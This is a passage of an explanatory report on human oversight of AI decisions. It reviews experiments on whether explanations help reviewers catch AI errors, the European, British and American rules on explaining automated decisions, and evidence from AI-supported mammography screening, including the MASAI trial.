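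Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The benefit of adding heat maps to the biased model was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a gain of about seven points. This result is striking because the heat maps made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

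*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports better results. In the study, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked pictures of circuit boards for defects, and 113 radiologists checked chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score, and some also saw a heat map. With the heat map, the average of accuracy on normal and abnormal images was 7.7 percentage points higher among the factory workers and 4.7 points higher among the radiologists.

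Factory workers with heat maps rejected more of the AI's wrong outputs and accepted more of its right ones. Radiologists with heat maps rejected somewhat fewer wrong outputs, but their wrongful-override rate fell from 27.6% to 17.9%. If the AI is wrong on 10% of images, the formula for errors after review gives the radiologists an error rate of about 29% without heat maps and 21% with them. So the heat maps helped the radiologists mainly by making them less likely to override correct outputs. The catch rates are uncertain because the published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five images in each experiment.

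A worker can probably tell at once whether a highlighted component is missing from a circuit board. A highlighted shadow on a lung is harder to judge, which may be why the heat maps helped the radiologists less.

Written reasons have had mixed results too. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

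Their figures give that conclusion little support. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), so part of the gain may have come from better advice. The gain disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, although it remained after a statistical adjustment for correctness. Results were much worse with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong and its justification was faulty, radiologists followed it 80% of the time.

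*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people chose whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. All participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people relied on wrong verdicts.

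| Experiment and explanation | Wrong outputs rejected without explanation | Wrong outputs rejected with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers, heat map | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists, heat map | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, list of five diagnoses | 69.4% | 20.0% |
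| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for uncertainty | 64.5% | 67.9% |

The figures from Spitzer and colleagues cover cases where both the diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong. A radiologist who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not necessarily find the right one.

Experiments with financial data give little support for using Shapley values in explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions of Shapley explanation reliably made reviewers more accurate than no explanation did, but several made them more confident. Technical measures of explanation quality also did not predict which versions people would find clear, so a vendor's high score for "faithfulness"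 is no evidence that its explanations will help a loan officer.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people, mostly without lending experience, judge loan applications. Showing them how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction did not make them significantly more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals seemed to raise accuracy and encouraged people to follow correct predictions, although people found them harder to understand. This result needs repeating with loan officers before a bank relies on it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that feature contributions, similar examples or both together improved the way people relied on AI.

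The same explanation can also affect people differently. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. When the AI was wrong and gave a written explanation, people without AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with AI experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did.

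Medical research shows similarly mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second increase was not significant.

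In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not significantly increase how closely clinicians followed the AI's suggestions. Several participants thought the reasons the AI listed were physiologically implausible. The paper also mentions a tool for choosing psychiatric medication whose explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations.

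### What to put in front of the reviewer

On this evidence, explanations seem most useful when the reviewer can quickly check them against something she can see. A list of Shapley values gives a caseworker nothing to check, because she cannot look inside the model. A statement that March's payslip is missing is more useful, especially if she can open the file with one click.

The documents matter more than the explanation that accompanies them. People in the experiment by Warren and colleagues said they used the evidence most often. Yet 83% of those without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. A summary can therefore make the caseworker less likely to read the payslips, which is another reason to have her open the file before the screen shows the model's grounds.

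If a bank does use Shapley values, it should keep the baseline fixed, record it and state the comparison in words, such as "compared with customers we accepted last year". The legal reasons that a refused applicant must receive are a separate matter.

Asking reviewers which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which people handled wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A more informative test is to give reviewers false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons behind suggested insulin doses in 10 cases without telling the clinicians. A bank could do the same with old applications. If loan officers are just as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are probably not reading them.

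## Telling the affected person why

A loan officer who gets a poor explanation can still open the file, but the applicant usually has only the refusal letter. To challenge the decision, she has to know that software was involved and why she was refused. She then needs a way to respond and a person who will reconsider the decision. European and British law cover these steps unevenly.

| Step | GDPR, solely automated decisions | AI Act, Annex III uses | UK GDPR, solely automated decisions |
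|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the organisation collects the data | From 2 December 2027 | When the organisation collects the data |
| Explanation of the decision | On request | On request | With the decision, under the ICO's draft guidance |
| Chance to respond | Yes, if the decision rests on contract or consent | No | Yes |
| New decision by a person | Yes, if the decision rests on contract or consent | No | Yes |

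### Notice that a system is in use

Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects someone's data must tell that person if it will use the data for significant, solely automated decisions, and explain the logic involved and the likely consequences. A bank would normally do this on the application form. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), part of the British draft guidance, gives the example of a shop that offers credit. The shop puts a short summary on the sign-up page with a link to the details, and reminds customers later when it uses their purchases to set credit terms.

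Telling people only the outcome is not enough. According to PPC Land (2026), the Dutch authority in the Uber case did not accept that a message about a deactivated account met the duty.

Article 26(11) of the AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, will require deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system". This applies even if the system only assists a human decision-maker, so a claimant should be told about a fraud model even when a caseworker decides her claim. The timing and level of detail are not specified. The provision also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it doesn't require anyone to tell a woman that such software analysed her mammogram.

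### A refused phone contract

The leading European case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its logic. The firm, which had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

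CK won in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the firm's account. It needed checking because the score the firm had disclosed showed very good credit, yet in its actual profiling the firm had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

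The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. Lawyers had long argued over whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in its preamble. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court held that this amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

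The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and clearly. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the company must meet it even if its system is complicated. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary, describes this type of explanation, known as a counterfactual, as a good method.

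The word "actually" may be the hardest part of the ruling to satisfy. A bank that uses a points scorecard can state exactly the principles it applied, but one that explains a black-box model with Shapley values or LIME may describe principles that the model did not apply. Counterfactuals are safer because the bank can rerun the model on the changed data and confirm that the result changes.

The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes rules like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

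Recent-ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on consumer law, points out that people still have no direct right to the weights. CK therefore depends on an official to check whether the firm's account is true. This is a limitation, though an authority with access to the model can check the account far better than she could with a formula. Arthur Cox (2025), a law firm, hopes that companies can often avoid the handover by giving a simple explanation without technical detail.

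Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. The European ruling came more than five years after CK's first victory, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

### When a person made the decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation, under Article 15, applies only to solely automated decisions, so a benefits office that adds a meaningful review also removes the claimant's right. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. In the European Commission's consolidated text, it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, whether or not a person was involved. BEUC and AlgoSoc both note that it applies only where the GDPR does not already provide a right to an explanation. Its main beneficiaries should therefore be people like the claimant, who could learn what part the fraud flag played and what else the caseworker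 relied on.

Article 86, like the duty to give notice, does not help the mammogram patient. It also sets no deadline and gives no right to a new decision. A person who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but that authority supervises AI systems and does not rehear benefit claims. BEUC wants guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

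Timing also limits Article 86, which probably almost nobody can use before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duty to give notice. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply yet, and when they start, the exemption for older systems will cover most of those already in use.

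The Sofia District Court has nevertheless started asking the Court of Justice what it means. One question came from a dispute over phone bills, and in December 2025 the Court rejected a follow-up from the same dispute for lack of information. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a pending case between two insurers, in which an expert used AI-assisted software to write a report for the court. The Bulgarian judges want to know whether the expert must give "a full account of the algorithm" or whether checking the result against professional experience is enough.

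### How much to explain, and when

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining solely automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that organisations would give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a specific one on request. The specific explanation would cover the personal data used, the weight of each factor in that decision, any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the outcome. The draft recommends starting with a short overview of the person's rights and the most relevant data, followed by further detail.

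The Dutch data protection authority is sceptical about complicated models. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), its draft guidance cites a study that found no current technique complete enough to let people control the decision. Before deploying an opaque model, an organisation would have to establish that it can explain the model's decisions. Asking a language model to explain itself would not count, because the model cannot examine its own workings. The authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026.

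Under the ICO's draft, British organisations would have to explain each solely automated, significant decision without waiting for a request. A refused borrower might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found. At the same time, the lender should explain how to challenge the decision. This is better for the borrower than the Dutch arrangement because she doesn't have to know she has a right to an explanation before she can get one. However, like the European right, Article 22C of the UK GDPR does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

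The borrower can then give her side, and a person must review the decision. The ICO expects this reviewer to consider any new evidence as well as the data the system used. The organisation has a month to act, or up to three months for complex or numerous requests. That is a long wait for someone whose income has stopped, and Article 22C does not require the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime.

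### Two letters about the same loan

Suppose that a bank in the EU automatically refuses the applicant from the earlier scoring example, who was 60 points short of the cut-off, and sends her this letter:

> You scored high on FEAT_DEBT_2, so you do not qualify for this loan. We may have used automated tools and information from third parties. Our scoring method is a trade secret. This decision is final.

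The opening sentence gives the outcome but explains nothing, because she can't tell what the code name refers to. The Dutch draft criticises a very similar sentence. The next sentence seems to tell her that the decision was automated, but "may" leaves her unsure whether software decided, and the draft cites an Amsterdam court that found such wording unclear. The bank then uses secrecy as a reason to explain nothing, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not allow. The bank also calls the decision final, which denies her right to contest it.

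A better letter needs only nine sentences:

| Sentence | Legal element |
|---|---|
| We have refused your application for a loan of €5,000. | The outcome |
| Our software made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. | Notice of an automated decision |
| It used the income (€2,000 a month) and debts (€12,000) on your form, and your credit history (one year) from the agency named below. | The personal data used and their source |
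| It adds points for income and years of credit history and subtracts points for debts, with an extra deduction if you owe over €10,000 and have under two years of history. | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| You scored 490 points and needed 550. | The result, including the score the bank created |
| With your other figures unchanged, you would have reached 550 with an income of €4,000, debts of €4,000 or five years of history. | How different data would have changed the result |
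| If any figure is wrong or we have missed something, please write to us and enclose any evidence. | The rights to correct data and to express a view |
| You can contest this decision, and a loan officer with power to approve the loan will then review it. | The rights to contest and to human intervention |
| You can also complain to the data protection authority. | Information about the right to complain |

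The bank might object that this letter reveals too much. An extra €2,000 of income would have closed the 60-point gap, so anyone can work out that €1,000 of income is worth 30 points. A competitor who collected enough letters could reconstruct the scorecard. Under the Dutch draft, a general worry like this does not justify withholding information. The bank would have to identify a concrete interest, explain as much as it could, and tell the applicant that it had limited the explanation and why.

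### Can people use an explanation?

There is much less evidence on explaining decisions to the people affected than on what the law requires. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports a Dutch survey of 1,480 people in which nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention. In citizen juries that the ICO helped to commission before 2020, most participants wanted explanations of AI decisions to resemble human explanations in situations where a human would normally give one. These findings concern awareness and preferences, so they do not show whether a refused applicant can find a mistake in a letter.

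Cau and Spano's loan experiment comes closer. Counterfactuals seemed to help the participants, most of whom had no lending experience, but these participants were judging other people's applications. Real applicants know their own income and debts, which should make errors easier to spot, but they may also be upset, short of time or unused to official letters.

Individual cases show that an explanation can expose a serious fault. The Dutch draft describes how a system automatically rejected a Finnish man's loan application. When he asked why, he discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. But many people do not know enough to ask for an explanation, as he did.

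A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people because of errors in their data, and 60 of them know they can ask for a review, as in the Dutch survey. Suppose also that half of those 60 request an explanation, half of the people who read it spot the error and object, and the reviewer corrects two-thirds of those cases. These last three rates are invented. The bank would then correct 10 of the 100 decisions. If every refusal letter included the explanation and mentioned the right to a review, 50 people would spot the error and the bank would correct about 33 decisions. Even then, and with the generous assumption that everyone reads the letter, two-thirds of the errors would remain, so a bank cannot rely on complaints to find them.

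The bank could measure one of these rates before it sends any letters. It could give volunteers a fictional applicant's payslips and a refusal letter with one wrong figure, and count how many notice the mistake and know what to do about it. The ICO's draft already advises organisations to assess whether their information might confuse people.

### Gaming the system

Organisations often worry that people will manipulate the rules if they know them. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO accepts that job applicants with too much information might "game the system".

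How serious this worry is depends on what people can change. An applicant who reads the good letter and pays her debts down to €4,000 has become a safer borrower, which is what the bank wants. If she invents a higher income instead, the bank can ask for payslips. The worry is more justified when a model uses a factor that is easy to change and has little to do with the risk, such as the time of day someone applies. The bank then has a reason to drop that factor as well as to hide it.

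Decisions are harder to explain in fraud detection. If a benefits office disclosed that its model flags anyone who changes bank account twice in three months, fraudsters would space their changes further apart. The office could still tell a claimant that it doubts her claim because her bank details changed, and ask her to confirm them, without revealing the threshold. An honest claimant could then respond, and a fraudster would learn less about how to avoid being flagged.

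### Persuading people to accept a bad decision

The Dutch authority counts it as an advantage that explanations can prevent unnecessary objections by helping people judge their chances of success. A plausible but mistaken explanation could prevent justified objections in the same way. In an experiment described earlier, people without AI experience usually switched to an AI's wrong answer when it came with a written explanation.

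An explanation protects the person best when it includes facts she can check. Few people can assess a claim that their "overall risk profile" was too high, but an applicant whose refusal letter says she owes €12,000 will know at once if she owes only €2,000. Stating her right to a review in the same letter also makes clear that she need not accept the bank's reasons.

This works for wrong data but not for an unfair rule. The Finnish lender could have sent a letter that truthfully mentioned only the applicant's income and debts, and he would have had no reason to suspect that his sex and language had counted against him. The Dutch draft would prevent this if the lender complied honestly, because the specific explanation it requires has to cover every personal detail the system used as a factor. If the lender left some out, the applicant would need an authority with access to the model to find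 them.

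## Overseeing AI in clinical care

Hospitals are better suited to human oversight than most offices. The reviewer is a specialist who could do the task without the software, and the patient's later health often shows whether the decision was right. Researchers have also run large trials on real patients, whereas most of the evidence on caseworkers and loan officers comes from invented cases.

### The rules a European hospital meets

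Software that reads scans has to satisfy two EU laws. The Medical Devices Regulation already applies. It requires an outside assessment, after which the manufacturer must monitor the device in use and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties on instructions and human oversight, but these don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

Under both laws, much depends on the manufacturer's declared purpose. Certifying software as an aid to radiologists does not show that it can safely clear scans without human review. A hospital that wants to use it that way needs a product certified for that purpose, and Article 26 of the AI Act will also require the hospital to follow the provider's instructions for use.

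### When American software escapes device regulation

American law gives the reviewer a larger role in deciding which rules apply. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance. The current version is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that it replaced a version of 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. The guidance is final but, unlike the statute, is not binding.

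Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
- it works with medical information, such as laboratory results or treatment guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct her judgement;
- it lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

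Mammography software analyzes images, so it fails the first condition however well it explains its output. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report, including a diagnosis based on guidelines. If the software also analyzes the image, the rules apply in full.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the data behind the model and the results of its validation. The output should also show anything unusual about the individual patient's data, such as a missing test. The clinician needs time to use this information, so software for urgent decisions does not qualify. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt from the device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. National Law Review, commenting on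 the 6 January version, warned that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings.

The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for treating urgent software more strictly. For other software, the condition is that the design makes review possible, so a developer can meet it without measuring whether clinicians actually review anything. The guidance says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the EU's high-risk class, but in the United States the chance to review can take software out of device regulation altogether. Patients there therefore depend more on clinicians doing the review.

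### The end of the model label

Since January 2025, another American rule has required certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show users 31 facts about the tool. They include who built and paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the federal health-records office, ONC, has issued a new rule abolishing this requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, most of the new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the old duties apply until then.

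ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. This is a good objection, because a purchasing committee can use a validation statistic to reject a tool, even if a doctor on shift can do little with it. ONC is also relying partly on FDA review, which does not cover many of these tools.

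Hospitals have reason to want this information. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an outside evaluation in which a sepsis model already in use scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Nonalgorithmic* advises hospitals to write the 31 items into purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

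### One scan, from score to signed report

Under the reading rule from MASAI, a large Swedish trial, software scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scan if it scores 10, and one reads it if it scores lower. The first act of oversight is therefore choosing the score that triggers a second reading, which someone does before the patient arrives.

A software update can change the effect of a threshold even when the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model on Norwegian scans. Of the cancers that screening had found, 87.1% received a score of 10 from the older version and 93.5% from the newer one. This update was an improvement, but a hospital could only know that by running both versions on old scans with known outcomes.

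The next choice is whether radiologists see the AI's results. In MASAI, the software also helped them detect suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, read the scans without seeing the AI's results. Hiding the results prevents the software's mistakes from influencing radiologists, but it also leaves them without help in finding tumours they have overlooked.

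A second reader finds cancers that the first misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, while two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements found 73.9%, with no increase in false alarms. Dropping the second reader for low-scoring scans could therefore mean missing some cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* allows a rough estimate of how many. Of 949 cancers found by screening, 69 scored below 10, and 21 of those were picked out by only one of the two radiologists. If the remaining reader were equally likely to be either of the two, she would miss about 10 of the 949, or 1%, though the software's marks might help her find some of them.

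Many screening programmes settle disagreements at a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss the doubtful scans. In ScreenTrustCAD, a scan with a high enough AI score went to the conference even if no radiologist had flagged it, but a woman could not be called back for tests on the AI score alone. This arrangement is sensible because it prevents a single reader from dismissing a correct warning.

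When a radiologist signs off a clear screening result, the hospital doesn't yet know whether it was right. Some women with a clear result will be diagnosed with cancer before their next screening is due, which is called an interval cancer. The hospital can review each of these women's earlier scans to see whether the software missed the tumour, the radiologist dismissed the software's correct mark, or no tumour was visible. Unless it traces these cases, it will find out about false alarms but not about missed cancers.

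### Wrong suggestions on purpose

The experiment with 27 radiologists, described earlier, tested what can go wrong when the reader sees the AI's opinion. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, led by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne, used a purported AI system whose suggestions the researchers controlled. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the results by experience:

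| Radiologists | Correct rating after a right suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy in a clinic. Dratsch told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that he had expected an effect on less experienced readers but was surprised to see it in highly experienced ones too.

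Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but departed from 17.7% of the right ones. By the formula for errors after review, their review would reduce errors only if the system were wrong in more than 28% of cases. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is about 51%. But the experiment counted any departure from the exact category as an error, even a change from one harmless category to another, which makes no difference to a patient. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they should be in screening, where most scans are normal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how many cancers radiologists miss because of automation bias.

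### Radiologists, AI and both together

Studies of real screening are more encouraging. In the Norwegian sample, the AI, set to raise false alarms as often as the first reader, found 68.3% of cancers and the reader found 68.6%. They did not always find the same ones. Of 305 interval cancers, which both radiologists had missed, 122 had an AI score of 10. This suggests that software and people make partly different mistakes, although a high score doesn't prove that a radiologist could have seen the tumour. Such a difference would explain why combining them can work in screening when so many other combinations of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone.

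*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises two prospective studies. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in how many women had to return for tests. The other study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several arrangements on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Neither arrangement was significantly worse than two radiologists. Even in the AI-alone arrangement, AI replaced radiologists only in deciding which scans went to the consensus conference, where radiologists still reviewed the scans it had flagged.

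The gains are smaller when radiologists read test sets. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which AI raised the share of cancers found from 83% to 86% and the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 77% to 79%. Reading time hardly changed.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it randomly assigned women to either AI-supported reading, under the rule described above, or reading by two radiologists without AI. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, with half in each group. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group.

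The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because extra detection is of limited value if it doesn't reduce them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard.

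Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". This claim is too strong, because the difference is about 11 women, with 53,000 in each group, and could easily be chance. The trial does show that radiologists can do much less reading without a large rise in interval cancers, which is an important result.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The difference comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, which raise sensitivity even if some of them would never have harmed anyone. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be tumours that doctors would otherwise have found at the next screening, and some may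 be overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. But small invasive tumours can also grow slowly, and MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

MASAI had no group in which AI worked alone, so it supports using AI alongside radiologists but can't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of sending high-scoring scans to two readers.

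### Doctors with language models

Language models have helped less with open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out what is wrong from a patient's history, symptoms and tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors was not significant.

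The doctors therefore had access to better answers than their own but mostly did not benefit from them. In the trials with planted errors described earlier, physicians had the opposite problem and followed bad advice. A hospital can have both problems at once, and urging doctors to trust the model either more or less would reduce one and worsen the other.

The 92% figure is a poor guide to how the model would perform on a ward, because someone had already examined the patients in the written cases and selected the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's work. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, so a doctor is less likely to improve on their answers to written cases, but she may still know things about the patient that nobody typed in.

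Under its guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values, provided that the software meets the other conditions and a clinician reviews and finalises the output. Some diagnostic tools built on language models could therefore reach hospitals without FDA review. The clinician's check would then be the main safeguard, although the evidence that such checks work is weakest for this kind of task. A general chatbot supplied without an account of how it was validated should still fail the fourth condition.

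### Do clinicians lose their skills?

A reviewer can correct software only if she remains good at the task herself. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI improves detection while it is in use. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

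In 2025, researchers studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some of their colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate among these experienced doctors fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A drop of six percentage points is large, since missed adenomas can become cancers.

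But the study was observational and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the two patient groups may have differed in age, health or reason for the examination. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for particular patients, which would change who was left for unassisted examinations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies after AI arrived. Doctors may therefore have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried, even if their skills were intact.

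Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the software's prompts, in which case the decline might be easy to reverse. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. A randomised study could give a clearer answer by assigning some doctors to regular sessions without AI and testing every participant unassisted after a year. Hospitals can schedule some unassisted work without waiting for the result, which would also show them how well their staff could manage if the software failed.

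The problem may be worse for trainees, who might not acquire the skill at all. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced readers followed the AI's wrong suggestions most often. Trainees who learn with AI from the start may never become the experts whom the hospital relies on to check it.

### Should AI clear low-risk scans alone?

Radiologists are scarce, and most of the screening scans they read show no cancer. If software could clear the least suspicious scans without a reader, radiologists would have more time for the rest. The calculation below uses the Norwegian data to estimate how many of the cancers found at screening would be missed if nobody read the scans with the lowest scores.

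| Scores that AI clears alone | Share of cancer-free scans cleared | Screening cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 3 of 949 (0.3%) |
| 1 to 5 | 58.4% | 15 of 949 (1.6%) |

In a programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women, radiologists would have to read roughly 15,000 scans with a score of 1 to find one cancer. A radiologist is unlikely to stay alert through that many scans, particularly if she can see the score. Low-scoring scans also included 74 of the 305 interval cancers, but requiring a radiologist to read those scans would help little, because two radiologists had already missed these cancers.

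*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a precedent in eye care, a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. The software identified 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It missed about one case in eight, but may still be better than nothing for someone who would otherwise not see an eye specialist.

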